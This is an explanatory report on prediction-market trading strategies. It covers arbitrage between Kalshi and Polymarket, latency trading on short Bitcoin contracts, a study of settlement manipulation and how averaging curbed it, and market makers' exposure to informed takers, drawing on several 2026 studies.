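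For the 1,000 most heavily traded links, prices in even the most active markets were typically 2–4% away from the level at which the trade would stop being profitable. Pairs of equivalent contracts were usually profitable to trade either nearly all the time or almost never. Pairs involving platforms such as Futuur were almost never profitable because the platforms' fees absorbed the whole price difference.

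The paper also simulates a trader who, starting in 2022, always bought the highest-yielding pair available and held it until resolution. That trader made 1,219% in 800 days over 15 trades. This is the paper's least convincing number, because it implies a return of about 19% per trade. That means paying around 84 cents for each guaranteed dollar, a gap several times the typical size. Always picking the widest gap also selects any false matches and barely traded markets in the data. The analysis also predates Polymarket's current fees.

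*Price Discovery Across Political Prediction Markets* (Aktuğ and Torul, 2026) found that nine venues disagreed by an average of 6.2 percentage points on Trump's chances in 2024. Six of the nine were sportsbooks, and the researchers converted their odds to probabilities without removing the bookmaker's margin, so traders could not have captured the full difference.

### Bitcoin contracts against Bitcoin options

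Options exchanges offer another price to compare with. A call option is the right to buy something at a set price on a set date, so its value depends on the chance that the market price ends up above that level. Portnaya (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Match Option Prices?*, used this to check three Polymarket contracts from 2023 on whether Bitcoin would finish a month above a given price. For each hour, she took the price of a call on the crypto exchange Binance and worked out how volatile traders must expect Bitcoin to be. She then used the standard Black–Scholes formula to calculate what a $1 bet on the same threshold should cost:

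$$P = e^{-r\tau}\,\Phi(d_2),$$

where r is the interest rate, τ the time left, and Φ(d₂) the probability, under the model, that Bitcoin ends above the threshold.

Polymarket's YES price for Bitcoin ending September above $27,000 averaged 40.4 cents over 214 hours, while the option-based value averaged 34.8 cents, a gap of 5.6 points. Across all three contracts, the gap averaged 6.3 points and took about four hours to shrink by half, which is slow for markets that never close.

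A trader can't be certain of collecting that difference. A call pays more the further Bitcoin rises, while the Polymarket contract pays a fixed $1, so the trader has to keep adjusting a Bitcoin position to offset one against the other. Portnaya simulated this with hourly adjustments. The 16 simulated trades earned an average of 6.7% each after costs, but the 95% interval runs from −0.8% to 14.3%, and one of the three contracts lost money on its only trade.

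The benchmark is also unreliable. When Portnaya repeated the September comparison with options from Deribit, another crypto exchange, the gap was 12.5 points instead of 5.6. The two samples cover different numbers of hours, so they are not strictly comparable, but a benchmark that can shift by 7 points is a poor guide to a 6-point mispricing. The Binance option's code gives an expiry of September 29, while the Polymarket contract's title refers to the end of September. Portnaya calls the match "close but not exact". A similar comparison of four contracts on the cryptocurrency Ether found an average gap of only 1.3 points, and the true gap could be zero.

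### Which price moves first?

When two prices differ, it helps to know which one is out of date. The out-of-date offer is the one about to disappear, so a trader should buy that half first and then hedge on the platform that leads. (Buying only the stale half is a speed trade, the subject of the next section.)

Aktuğ and Torul studied where price changes begin, using prices taken every five minutes from January to November 2024. Their main measure, the information share, estimates how much of the lasting movement in the price that all venues follow began on each venue. Polymarket had 47.5%, the British betting exchange Betfair had 37.1%, and no sportsbook had more than 11%. In the last month before the election, after Kalshi had opened its market, Polymarket had 44%, Kalshi 41% and Betfair under 6%.

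These numbers are too unreliable to build a strategy on. The 90% interval for Polymarket in that last month runs from 1.3% to 64.8%, and Kalshi's runs from 0.8% to 41.7%. The leader also changed over time. From May to July, Betfair and the bookmaker William Hill were ahead, and Polymarket contributed only 5–10%. With hourly instead of five-minute data, Betfair led.

Aktuğ and Torul attribute Polymarket's lead at short intervals to its pricing algorithm, which adjusts the price instantly with each trade. But according to Gebele and Matthes, Polymarket had replaced its algorithmic pools with an order book by then. Polymarket's price also changed in only 1.1% of five-minute intervals in the data, which seems inconsistent with $3.6 billion of trading on the election. It seems safe to conclude that exchanges led sportsbooks, because the sportsbooks updated their odds so rarely, but it is unsettled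 which exchanges led the others.

### Arbitrage or a bet on the rules?

Gebele and Matthes checked the market pairs they had classed as equivalent against the actual outcomes, where available, and found that the platforms disagreed only on the New York temperature markets. If that is typical, the chance of a costly disagreement on an average pair is well below the 1.2% at which our first example would break even after fees.

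But traders look for wide price gaps, and gaps are widest where the rules differ, so the platforms probably disagree much more often on the pairs traders buy than on the average pair. The data also stop before the two disputes of 2026 and exclude sports. Nechepurenko set out the conditions for a matched comparison of Kalshi and Polymarket rulings but has not yet produced one, so there is no good estimate of the disagreement rate for the pairs traders buy.

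Trades across platforms come closest to true arbitrage when both contracts cover an event such as a final score or a central bank's interest rate decision and have the same official source, deadline and cancellation rules. The trader buys YES on one and NO on the other for less than a dollar in total. Buying YES on a broader contract and NO on a narrower one is just as close to arbitrage if the pair also costs less than a dollar. The remaining risks are practical, such as the second order failing or a platform delaying payment.

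For the Khamenei contracts, YES on Kalshi plus NO on Polymarket paid $1 if he stayed or was ousted, but only about 40 cents if he died in office. With an 8% chance of death before the deadline, the pair was worth 95 cents, so anyone who paid 96 cents expecting a certain 4-cent profit was overpaying. To know that, a trader had to read both rulebooks and forecast the chance that a man in his eighties, in a country at risk of attack, would die before the deadline. Traders who got that forecast wrong lost money to those who got it right.

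## How do fast traders profit from news and stale prices?

A fast trader can profit from a single out-of-date price, while arbitrageurs look for prices that are inconsistent with each other.

### A 60-cent offer after the news

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a minister resigns by the end of the month, and Ben has offered to sell 500 YES contracts at $0.60. At 2:00 p.m. a newspaper reports that she has told colleagues she will resign on Friday, and the probability rises to 0.95. Ben's offer is now stale, but it stays in the order book until he cancels it or somebody accepts it.

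Ana's software reads the newspaper's feed and sends an order. If it arrives before Ben's cancellation, her expected profit per contract is

$$0.95 \times 0.40 - 0.05 \times 0.60 = 0.35.$$

She pays $300 for the 500 contracts and expects to make $175 before fees. Kalshi's general taker fee would be $8.40. She can also sell before Friday, which removes the 5% risk that the minister stays. Once other traders are bidding $0.93, she would gain 33 cents per contract before fees.

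The next trader might find an offer at $0.70, and the one after that an offer at $0.94, which is hardly worth taking. The first trader makes most of the money, and the available stale offers limit the total profit. Ben expects to lose exactly what Ana expects to gain, and makers have to recover such losses from their other customers.

An exchange can protect Ben by charging takers a fee or by delaying their orders. *Maker Protection*, a documentation page for the crypto exchange Kraken's derivatives markets, explains that the delay gives makers time to react to new information. A fee of 1 or 2 cents hardly matters when the offer is 35 cents out of date, but it wipes out the profit when the gap is 1 cent. A delay works whatever the size of the gap, provided Ben can cancel before it ends.

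### Bitcoin contracts that trail Binance

Polymarket lists contracts that pay $1 if Bitcoin ends a five-minute or fifteen-minute window at or above its starting price. The news here is the Bitcoin price itself, which changes many times a second on Binance, the largest crypto exchange. A trader needs Binance's live feed, a quick connection to Polymarket, and a formula that turns a Bitcoin price into a probability. Ignoring any trend in the price, a simple version is

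$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{x}{\sigma\sqrt{\tau}}\right),$$

where x is how far Bitcoin stands above its starting price, as a fraction, σ is its volatility per minute, τ is the number of minutes left, and Φ is the normal distribution function. With an annual volatility of 50% (an assumed figure), σ is about 0.07%. If Bitcoin sits at its starting price and then jumps by 0.05%, the probability goes from 50% to 59% with ten minutes left, and to 77% with one minute left. Offers posted before the jump are suddenly 9 or 27 cents too cheap.

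Young (2026), in *OpenMarket*, recorded prices on Binance and Polymarket between February and May 2026, which gives an idea of how long stale offers last. Binance's price moved at least 0.05% within a second 15,148 times. In 4,272 of those cases (28%), the best bid for Polymarket's "up" contract moved the same way within two seconds, with a median delay of 347 milliseconds. Young timed everything on one computer's clock, so the result doesn't depend on the two exchanges' clocks agreeing. But the median excludes moves with no matching response within two seconds, and it measures the delay to the first one-cent change in the bid, which may be well short of the full adjustment.

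Young also reports a median lag of only 16 milliseconds, measured by the exchanges' own clocks. This figure is uncertain by about 99 milliseconds in either direction, so it doesn't establish which exchange was first. It comes from pairing each Polymarket update with the Binance price nearest in time. Binance prices arrive almost continuously, so the nearest one is usually close whether or not it caused the update. The 347-millisecond figure is the better guide to how long a stale offer survives.

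He tried to make money from this data, but none of his strategies was profitable after fees and the spread. His published model used 43 measures of prices and order flow to predict whether Bitcoin would finish up or down. On data it had not been trained on, its Brier score was 0.165, slightly worse than the 0.163 for Polymarket's midpoint. Simulated trades based on the model lost about 11.6% of the stake on average, assuming a 1% fee and 0.5% slippage.

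Young's result shows that a trader who has the Binance data but acts at ordinary moments has no advantage over Polymarket's own price. It doesn't show that latency trading loses money. At about 270 large moves a day and a third of a second each, the stale moments he measured total around a minute and a half per day, so they barely affect a score averaged over the whole day.

Evidence of the profits is mostly anecdotal. Finance Magnates describes bots that bought when the odds were near even and sold moments later, once the odds had caught up with prices on the crypto exchanges. At least one wallet made thousands of these trades in a month with a very high success rate, but the article doesn't name the wallet or give its profit. A trader on X, quoted in DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Users Approve Of New Fees On 15-Minute Crypto Markets*, claims without data that such bots were "printing hundreds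 of thousands".

Better numbers are hard to get because of how Polymarket records trades. The public order-book feed is fast enough to capture a lag of a third of a second, but *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (Dubach, 2026) explains that it doesn't identify who accepted an offer, so it can't be used to tell who profited. The blockchain identifies both parties, but it records trades in blocks about two seconds apart, too far apart to show the lag.

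### Fees and delays on short crypto contracts

Polymarket changed the rules for these contracts repeatedly during 2026. Most of the dates below come from its developer changelog (Polymarket, 2026), and the June entry comes from a trade report, *Polymarket Locks Taker Orders to Curb Automated Gaming* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| January 5 | Taker fee on 15-minute crypto contracts, up to 1.56 cents at a price of 50 cents |
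| February 12 | Five-minute contracts open with the same fee |
| March 6 | The fee extends to all new crypto contracts |
| June 5 | Takers can no longer cancel an order during its 250-millisecond delay |
| August 7 | Settlement on an average price: 30 seconds for five-minute contracts, 60 seconds for 15-minute and four-hour contracts |
| August 14 | Five-minute contracts also move to a 60-second average |
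| August 17 | Taker delay on crypto cut from 250 to 50 milliseconds |
| September 4 | Taker delay raised to 150 milliseconds |
| November 20 | Fee rate falls from 0.07 to 0.05 for five- and 15-minute Bitcoin contracts, and to 0.01 for all other crypto |

Polymarket may not have meant the fee to stop bots, despite what press coverage suggests. According to The Defiant's *Polymarket Bets on Degens*, the platform's stated purpose was to pay makers, and users on social media assumed that bots were the target. Either way, the fee is highest at even odds, where Finance Magnates reports that the bots were most active.

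A trader who buys and then sells near 50 cents pays the fee twice and loses the one-cent spread, a total of 4.5 cents per contract at the 0.07 rate. In the example above, with ten minutes left, a 0.05% jump in Bitcoin is worth 9 cents and is still profitable to trade, but a 0.02% jump is worth only about 3.7 cents and isn't. So the fee should have removed the many small trades and left the larger ones. At the new rates, the round trip costs 3.5 cents on Bitcoin contracts and 1.5 cents on contracts for other cryptocurrencies, so trading a 0.02% jump in Bitcoin is barely profitable again.

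If makers take Young's median of 347 milliseconds to respond to a Binance move, a taker facing a 250-millisecond delay has to get an order to Polymarket within about 97 milliseconds of seeing the move to beat them. A 50-millisecond delay leaves 297 milliseconds, which is comfortable for a well-placed bot, and the present 150-millisecond delay leaves 197. These figures are rough, since makers may have been quicker or slower by the autumn. Polymarket's earlier delays were also inconsistent. MEXC, a crypto exchange that republishes news, carried a report that traders had noticed a 500-millisecond delay disappear without any announcement.

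Before June 5, orders weren't locked during the delay, so a trader could send a buy order every time Bitcoin ticked up, watch Binance for 250 milliseconds, and cancel if the price came back down. The delay was supposed to protect makers, but it let takers see the next quarter-second of price movement before committing to a trade.

It is unclear whether the fees and delays worked, because there seems to be no published comparison of latency traders' profits before and after either one. Dune, a blockchain data company, puts the fee income for the first three months at $24 million. Even at the highest fee, that takes more than a billion contracts, so takers clearly didn't leave. But Dune also notes that one-tap trading tools on Telegram produce small, rapid trades that look just like a bot's. The $24 million could have come from latency traders with large enough margins or from gamblers who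 don't mind a fee of a cent and a half.

The November fee cut is a better test of whether the fee was keeping latency traders away. If it was, more of them should return to contracts on Ether and other coins, where the peak fee fell from 1.75 cents to 0.25 cents, than to short Bitcoin contracts, where it fell only to 1.25 cents. Anyone could check this from wallet records.

### Moving the price instead of following it

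The switch to an average settlement price has much better evidence behind it, but it concerned a different kind of fast trader. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, studied people who bought a five-minute Bitcoin contract and then traded Bitcoin itself in the last few seconds to push its price to the side of the threshold they had bet on. This could be profitable because the contract settled on the price at a single instant, so a brief push could turn a worthless contract into one worth a dollar.

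After the five-minute contracts launched in February, net order flow on Binance in the last ten seconds before each close rose by about 50%. The increase was largest when the contract was close to even, and the price partly reversed within ten seconds, as expected if the trades carried no information. Dai and colleagues classed the roughly 1,600 cycles with the most unusual final flow as manipulated. In these cycles, sides the market had rated 90–100% likely to win lost 34% of the time when the final flow went against them, compared with 1% in normal cycles. Traders who bought the likely winner at 95 cents for a quick profit were exposed to that risk.

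Dai and colleagues identified 821 wallets as likely manipulators. In the manipulated cycles over two months, these wallets made $8.2 million and retail traders lost $7.6 million.

With a 60-second average, a push in the last ten seconds moves the settlement price only a sixth as much. After the switch to this average, the bursts of late trading largely disappeared, and the remaining pushes no longer changed who won. The same method identified 921 wallets that made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the switch. Those wallets made $8,000 over the same length of time afterwards.

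The drop in profits is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose wallets that had made money in the first period. Some of those traders would have been lucky, and their profits would have fallen under any rules. Others may have moved to new wallets. The change in Binance order flow doesn't have this problem and points the same way, so averaging very probably did reduce manipulation.

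Settling on a 60-second average should also have reduced the value of speed in the last minute, though Dai and colleagues don't test this. If Bitcoin jumps by an amount J with t seconds left, and t is under 60, the settlement price moves by only J × t/60. Ten seconds before the close, five-sixths of the average is already fixed. A last-second signal from Binance is therefore worth less, but a trader who tracks the running average may now have an advantage over one who looks only at the current price.

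### Live sport

During a live match, fast traders use a feed from the venue that reports goals or baskets faster than other traders' feeds. Television viewers see a goal some seconds after people in the stadium do, so traders who rely on a broadcast leave stale offers that faster traders can take.

Suppose a goal raises a team's chance of winning from 55% to 80%. A trader who buys at the old price of 55 cents gains about 25 cents per share. Polymarket says it raised its sports fee rate from 0.03 to 0.05 in July 2026, but the fee at that price is still only 1.2 cents per share. Fees do little to deter trading on jumps this large, so preventing it requires delaying orders.

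Crypto.com, which runs a US-regulated exchange that lists sports contracts, holds customers' orders on games for three seconds, according to Bloomberg's *Wall Street Gets a 3-Second Head Start Over Retail in Event Bets* (2025). If a fan in the stadium sends an order one second after a goal, it can't execute until the four-second mark. By then, a market maker whose data feed reported the goal at two seconds has cancelled its old quotes. The fan can trade at the old price only if the maker's feed reports the goal more than four seconds after it happens.

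The delay does not apply to market makers, so they can update their prices before customers' orders arrive. But if they can also accept offers without waiting, the fastest maker can still profit by taking a slower maker's stale offer, and the delay only changes who collects the profit.

There is little evidence on how much fast traders earn from live sport. The closest is the NBA study by Cheng and colleagues. In each gap it found between moneyline and spread prices, at least one price was presumably out of date. The gaps lasted a median of 16 seconds, which suggests that some sports prices lag by seconds, whereas Bitcoin contracts lag by a fraction of a second. However, too few contracts were on offer for fast traders to earn much.

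### Decided but not yet paid

When a game ends, the winner is known, but the platform may not resolve the contract until later. Some offers made before the end of the game remain open, and a trader with a script that checks for finished games can take them. These old offers account for most of the single-market gaps that Cheng and colleagues found in the NBA data.

Once the forgotten offers are gone, the winning side typically trades a little below a dollar. A person who sells at $0.99 then is probably doing so deliberately, to get their money sooner, and the buyer is in effect lending it to them until the platform pays out. After a fee of 0.05 cents (at the sports rate), the buyer makes 0.95 cents on each contract. That is an excellent return if the platform pays the next day, but about 6% a year if it takes two months.

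This trade depends on knowing when the platform will pay. Polymarket's data service now provides estimates for contracts that have a proposed ruling. Normally the estimate is the end of the period for challenging the proposal. If somebody challenges it, the question goes to a vote through UMA, the oracle that handles disputes, and the estimate becomes the earliest date the vote could end. Polymarket warns that the vote can run into a later round. The delay is therefore longest when the ruling is in doubt, which is also when the buyer would most like to exit the position.

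One bad ruling costs the buyer about 99 cents and wipes out the gains from more than 100 good ones. Anyone who saw Cardi B dancing on stage at the Super Bowl, decided the matter was settled and paid more than 26 cents for YES on Kalshi lost money. Viewers could see her dancing but couldn't be sure how Kalshi would apply the contract's rules to it. Buyers who overlook that uncertainty are forecasting the ruling without realizing it.

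### Is speed a kind of forecasting?

In the minister example, as with the snow sensor, Ana has a forecasting edge only until the price catches up. Her expected Brier score is 0.0475 and the stale price's is 0.17, a very large difference by forecasting standards, but the price reaches her estimate of 0.95 a minute later.

Ana also didn't need an accurate forecast. After Kalshi's fee, buying at 60 cents is profitable on average if the true probability is above about 61.7%. A trader who read the report and roughly guessed 70% would have placed the same order and made the same money. Either trader only had to get the direction right and buy before others did.

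One way to separate the two is to replay the trade with the order arriving a few seconds later. Ana's profit disappears, because Ben has cancelled. Someone who bought at 60 cents the week before, having worked out that the minister's position was hopeless, would have lost nothing by being a few seconds slower. (Whether profits from entering early like this reflect skill is a separate question.)

The replay test can overstate the role of speed. When the news is a long court ruling, the test would attribute some of the profit to speed, although understanding the ruling was the hard part. It helps to compare the trader's estimate with the price after others have had time to read the ruling. If the estimate matches the price an hour later, the trader was quick to reach a conclusion that the market would have reached anyway. If the market first settles on the wrong reading and the trader's estimate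 turns out to be better, the trader showed forecasting skill. The Bitcoin contracts require no interpretation, since anyone with the formula and the Binance price gets nearly the same number, so almost all of the profit is a reward for speed.

Stale prices can also distort a comparison between a forecaster's probabilities and market prices, even when no trading is involved. If one of the market prices is as stale as Ben's, the forecaster gains a Brier score advantage of 0.1225 on that question. Averaged over 300 questions, this adds about 0.0004 to the forecaster's advantage, as much as correcting 5-cent contracts to their true 3% on every question. Comparing the forecast with the price a few minutes after the news would remove most of this false advantage.

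## How do market makers earn money without a view on the outcome?

A maker who posts a stale offer loses whatever a fast trader makes from it. Makers keep posting offers because most takers are neither fast nor especially well informed, and accept a slightly worse price to trade immediately.

### Quoting both sides

Suppose YES on some event is worth $0.50, and Ben now works as a market maker. He bids $0.49 for YES and offers to sell it at $0.51. He has no opinion about the event and takes the $0.50 estimate from the market, using either the midpoint of other people's bids and offers or the price on a busier platform. When one taker sells to him and another buys from him, he gains 2 cents and has no position left.

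Takers' buy and sell orders seldom match. If they buy 600 contracts from Ben and sell him 400, he makes $8 on the 400 that match, and he has sold 200 more YES contracts than he bought. This position is his inventory. He gains $102 on it if the event doesn't happen and loses $98 if it does, so he ends at +$110 or −$90. His average profit is $10, or 1 cent for each of the 1,000 contracts. He would have made the same $10 if the orders had matched, so inventory causes all of his risk without changing his average profit.

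That average holds only if the takers know no more than Ben does. One way to check is to see where the midpoint stands some minutes after each trade. Dalen (2026), in *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets*, gives the standard formulas. For a trade at price P, with midpoint M at the time and M′ a few minutes later,

$$\text{effective spread} = 2d(P - M), \qquad \text{realized spread} = 2d(P - M'),$$

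where d is +1 if the taker bought and −1 if the taker sold. The difference between the two is the adverse selection. (The factor of 2 turns the gain on one trade into a full spread.) If a taker buys from Ben at $0.51 and the midpoint then rises from $0.50 to $0.503, the effective spread is 2 cents, the realized spread is 1.4 cents and adverse selection took 0.6. On that single contract, Ben earned 1 cent of spread and gave back 0.3 cents.

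### What a few informed takers cost

Now suppose some takers already know the outcome. If the event is going to happen, they buy YES from Ben at $0.51, and he loses 49 cents on each contract. If it isn't, they sell him YES at $0.49, and he loses 49 cents again. Everyone else still pays him 1 cent. If α is the informed share of takers, Ben breaks even when

$$(1-\alpha)\times 1 = \alpha \times 49,$$

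so α is 2%. One informed taker in 50 wipes out his income from the other 49.

Most informed takers don't know the outcome for certain. They might have a better estimate than the market's, and Ben's loss depends on how much better it is.

| What the informed takers know | Ben's average loss to them, per contract | Informed share at which he breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome | 49 cents | 2% |
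| The true probability is 0.70, not 0.50 | 19 cents | 5% |
| The true probability is 0.60 | 9 cents | 10% |
| The true probability is 0.52 | 1 cent | 50% |

Fees tighten these limits. In Kalshi markets that charge makers, the fee on a contract priced near 50 cents is about 0.44 cents, which lowers the 2% limit to about 1.1%.

A dealer in shares has the same problem on a smaller scale, because a share rarely falls to zero in an afternoon, while one side of every event contract ends at zero. Suppose a share is worth $50, the dealer quotes 1 cent either side, and informed buyers know of news worth 4 cents. The dealer loses 3 cents to each informed buyer and earns 1 cent from each other taker, so it breaks even when informed buyers make up a quarter of all takers.

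Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, write the general condition for takers who know that the event will happen. With prices in cents, a midpoint of P and a half-spread of s, a maker who lives on the spread alone needs

$$s \ge \alpha\,(100 - P).$$

If a fifth of takers are informed and the midpoint is 50 cents, a maker needs a half-spread of 10 cents to break even. Ben would have to quote 40 and 60, and another maker would undercut him. With that many informed takers, no symmetric quote is wide enough near the ends of the price range. At a midpoint of 90 cents, the offer can't go above a dollar, so the half-spread can't exceed 10 cents. Ben loses 90 cents, less the half-spread, when he buys from someone who knows the event won't happen. Even with the widest symmetric quote, he breaks even only if no more than about 11% of takers are informed.

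### How a quoting model sets its prices

Ben also has to decide how far from the midpoint to quote. If he quotes closer, more takers accept his offers, but he earns less from each. Most models of this choice build on a 2008 paper by Avellaneda and Stoikov, in which the rate of incoming trades falls exponentially as the quote moves away from the midpoint. *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* (Feil and Nendel, 2026) adapts the idea to contracts that pay $1 or nothing. The maker in this model takes the market price as the true probability and expects it to stay the same on average, so he needs no view on the event.

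The maker chooses bids and asks to maximize the expected value of

$$X_T + q_T Y \;-\; \gamma_T\, q_T^2\, p_T(1-p_T) \;-\; \gamma \int_0^T q_t^2\, \varsigma_t^2\, dt.$$

Here X is cash, q is inventory, Y is the contract's payout (1 or 0), p is the price, ς is the price's volatility, and T is the moment before resolution. The first two terms are the maker's final wealth. The γ_T term penalizes inventory held at resolution, and the γ term penalizes holding inventory while the price moves. Both penalties grow with the square of the position, so doubling the position quadruples them.

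Solving this problem gives a number z for each side of the book, which is the cost, in added risk, of taking on one more contract. In a simple version, where the rate of trades falls as $e^{-k\delta}$ with the distance δ from the midpoint, the maker picks δ to maximize $e^{-k\delta}(\delta - z)$. The answer is

$$\delta = \frac{1}{k} + z.$$

The 1/k is the ordinary margin. Feil and Nendel let k rise from 35 to 50 over a contract's life, so this margin shrinks from about 2.9 cents to 2 cents. (Their full version also adjusts the rate of trades for prices near 0 and 1.)

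The z shifts the quotes when Ben holds inventory. Suppose the margin is 2 cents and he owns more YES than he wants. Buying another contract adds risk worth, say, 0.5 cents, and selling one removes the same amount. He then bids 2.5 cents below the midpoint and offers 1.5 cents above it, so his quotes are $0.475 and $0.515 instead of $0.48 and $0.52. Takers become more likely to buy from him than to sell to him, and his inventory shrinks. Traders call this skew. Ben lowers his quotes only to reduce his inventory, though other people might read them as pessimism about the event.

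The spread narrows over most of the contract's life, because Feil and Nendel assume that takers become choosier about price near the end. It widens again just before resolution if the price is close to 50 cents, because the penalty term p(1 − p) is 0.25 at that price, compared with 0.0475 at 95 cents. Ben also has little time left to sell whatever he buys. At prices near 0 or 100 cents, inventory carries so little risk that it hardly moves the quotes.

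Feil and Nendel simulated 10,000 contracts that started at 50 cents and compared their market maker with one who ignores inventory. Average profit was nearly the same, but the standard deviation of profit fell from 28.11 to 10.34, and the average loss in the worst 5% of runs fell from 40.50 to 9.68. These figures depend on parameters they chose for illustration and didn't fit to any real market.

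More importantly, the simulation has no informed traders. Orders arrive independently of the price's random movements, so nobody buys because they know good news is coming. Ben can use the model to manage the $110-or-minus-$90 problem, but not to survive the 2%.

*Who Aggregates Information?* (Zang, Andrade and Nakajima, 2026) models a market maker who posts quotes before a piece of news and can't cancel them, so the maker's only protection is to quote far from the fair price. If the news will move the fair price from 50 cents to either 46 or 54, an offer to sell at 51 loses money whenever the news is good. An offer at 55 is safe because informed traders won't buy at that price. Anyone who does buy overpays by 1 cent after good news and by 9 cents after bad news. The maker gives up most of the trading but profits on the trades that remain. In practice, makers can cancel, so they can quote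 closer to the fair price if they cancel quickly enough.

### Who the makers are

Anyone can post a bid on either side. Kalshi said in 2025 that large institutions supplied about 5% of matched bids, and that more than 2,000 smaller makers, some of them individuals, supplied the rest. Bartlett and O'Hara quote that figure and also describe the exchange's formal program, in which selected firms promise to keep quotes on both sides in return for lower fees and adjusted position limits. Susquehanna International Group, a trading firm with a background in sports betting, was reportedly the first to join. Citadel Securities, IMC and Hudson River Trading, all large market makers in shares, had stayed out through early 2026, partly because they had nothing to hedge an event contract with.

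Kalshi also has an affiliated firm, Kalshi Trading, that makes markets on the exchange. The company advertises that it has "no house", but Davis-Diver (2026), in *The House Always Wins, Even on House-less Kalshi*, writes that the affiliate wins when the customers on the other side of its trades lose. She also reports that Kalshi recruits hedge funds and quantitative trading firms as makers and gives them exclusive perks. Yang, in *Why Regulators Are Scrutinizing Prediction Markets' Trading Arms*, reports that regulators are now looking at the platforms' in-house traders. An affiliate doesn't need to forecast better than Ben, but customers may reasonably worry that it sees their orders sooner or pays less to trade.

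### Informed trading on Kalshi

Bartlett and O'Hara have the best evidence on whether makers can stay profitable against informed takers. They studied 41.6 million Kalshi trades in 478,167 markets from July 2021 to March 2026. Using Kalshi's records of which side the taker bought and how each contract resolved, they calculated what the maker on every trade would have earned by holding to resolution. They compared "single-name" markets with "broad-based" ones. Single-name markets concern one person or company, such as whether a chief executive will leave, and a few insiders may know the answer. Broad-based markets concern things like inflation, the S&P 500 or the price of Bitcoin, where no single person is likely to know the outcome.

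To measure informed trading, they estimated how far the price moves when takers buy more of one side than the other in a five-minute interval. They measured prices in log-odds because a 1-cent move means much more at 5 cents than at 50. The same imbalance moved prices significantly further in single-name markets, after controlling for trading volume and price level. Almost none of the movement reversed, which suggests that it reflected information rather than a temporary shortage of offers.

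Makers charge for this, though not much. Using only trades within five minutes of a recorded quote, Bartlett and O'Hara found that the half-spread in single-name markets was wider by 0.7 cents, or 1.2 cents when weighted by volume. Across all trades with usable quotes, it averaged about 3 cents. By the formula above, at a midpoint of 50 cents, that covers makers' losses to informed takers only if those takers are no more than 6% of the total. If the spread were makers' only income, we would expect them to lose money in single-name markets or leave them.

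Makers earned 1.91 cents per contract in single-name markets, compared with 0.82 cents in broad-based markets. They were on the winning side of 63.4% of single-name contracts, with an average gain of 16.34 cents on those and an average loss of 23.13 cents on the rest.

These figures leave out the maker fees that Kalshi has charged in some markets since April 2025, which could take about half the profit in broad-based markets but less than a quarter in single-name ones. Bartlett and O'Hara also assume that makers hold every position until resolution, which they couldn't check on Kalshi because its public data don't identify accounts. On Polymarket, they found that makers held 92% of their positions until resolution in markets that resolve on a single event.

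### Who pays for the informed takers

Takers in single-name markets like to buy YES. It made up 61% of the contracts they bought, while only about a third of contracts were in markets that resolved YES. They also overpaid. Contracts priced in the forties resolved YES 37% of the time, and the typical single-name market traded 4.5 points above its actual rate of YES outcomes. In broad-based markets the gap was only 0.2 points. (The related pattern of poor returns on unlikely outcomes belongs with the known price biases.)

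Splitting makers' single-name profits by what takers bought and how the market resolved shows where the money came from.

| Market resolved | Makers' result against takers who bought YES | Makers' result against takers who bought NO | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| NO | +$18.22 million | −$11.97 million | +$6.25 million |
| YES | −$8.31 million | +$6.65 million | −$1.66 million |

Bartlett and O'Hara conclude that optimistic YES buyers cover makers' losses to informed traders, and that this subsidy is largest where informed trading is worst. Their clearest case is the market on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the 2026 Super Bowl. After his stepson mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, members reportedly bought NO, and the price fell from about 70 cents to 30. Makers still made $29,274 overall because takers also bought 518,000 YES contracts at an average of 19 cents.

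The subsidy can fail. Another market asked whether Netflix would say "Warner Bros" on an earnings call. An executive said "Warner Brothers", which didn't count under the rules, and takers who had noticed bought 210,000 NO contracts over the next 40 minutes. Makers lost $85,407 during the call. Takers could make that trade by reading the rules carefully, without inside information.

The table overstates what informed takers earned because everyone who bought YES wins when a market resolves YES, including those who guessed. In Ben's example, the 200 extra buyers could take $98 from him even if all of them were guessing. The evidence of informed trading comes from the price movements, not from the size of the negative cells.

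Optimistic YES buyers may not have overpaid by enough to cover makers' losses to informed takers. If makers earned about 3 cents of spread and kept only 1.91, those losses exceeded the overpayment by about 1 cent, and the spread covered the difference. This estimate is rough because usable quotes exist for only about 7% of trades and some are nearly an hour old, but it suggests that the spread matters more than the study's emphasis on optimism implies.

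Ben can collect this subsidy without knowing about it. He quotes evenly around the midpoint, but more takers buy YES than NO, so he ends up holding NO in markets where NO is too cheap. A trader who knows about the subsidy could only sell YES and never bid for it. In the same data, that strategy would have earned $9.91 million before fees, compared with $4.58 million for quoting both sides. But its results varied more than three times as much from market to market, and its risk-adjusted return was a third lower. The worst fifth of its markets all resolved YES. Ben's bids protect him in such markets because he buys cheap YES contracts from people who are wrongly betting on NO.

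A market maker can also get some warning of informed trading from the orders. Bartlett and O'Hara divided each market's trading into blocks of $500 and measured how one-sided the previous 20 blocks had been, counting only prices between 30 and 70 cents. In single-name markets, makers earned an average of $41 on the next block when recent trading had been most balanced and lost $12 when it had been most one-sided. In broad-based markets, one-sided trading did not predict makers' profits, presumably because a burst of buying in a Bitcoin contract is mostly a reaction to Bitcoin's price, which can reverse. So a maker in single-name markets has a reason to widen or cancel quotes after a one-sided run, even without knowing what the buyers know.

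### Does winning 56.8% of the time show forecasting?

Zang and colleagues studied 275 of Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts, covering about a day and 738,393 trades worth $10.38 million. Makers ended up on the winning side 56.8% of the time. The study sorted accounts into makers and retail traders by how they quoted. Accounts that consistently acted as makers gained $45,300 after fees, while retail traders lost $66,700. About 91% of the makers' profit came when the contracts resolved, and the rest came from buying and selling beforehand.

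A win rate is weak evidence of forecasting skill without the prices paid. Makers who earned only the spread might be expected to make more of their profit before resolution and to win closer to half the time, but anyone who buys mostly favorites at fair prices will win more than half the time. On Kalshi, makers in single-name markets won 63.4% of the time and needed 58.6% to break even, given the size of their average win and loss. In the Bitcoin sample, makers' profits came from contracts they bought above 50 cents, with $52,400 from those between 50 and 80 cents and $24,800 from those above 80. The makers' profit shows that they paid less than their contracts turned out to be worth, but it was only 0.4% of the money traded.

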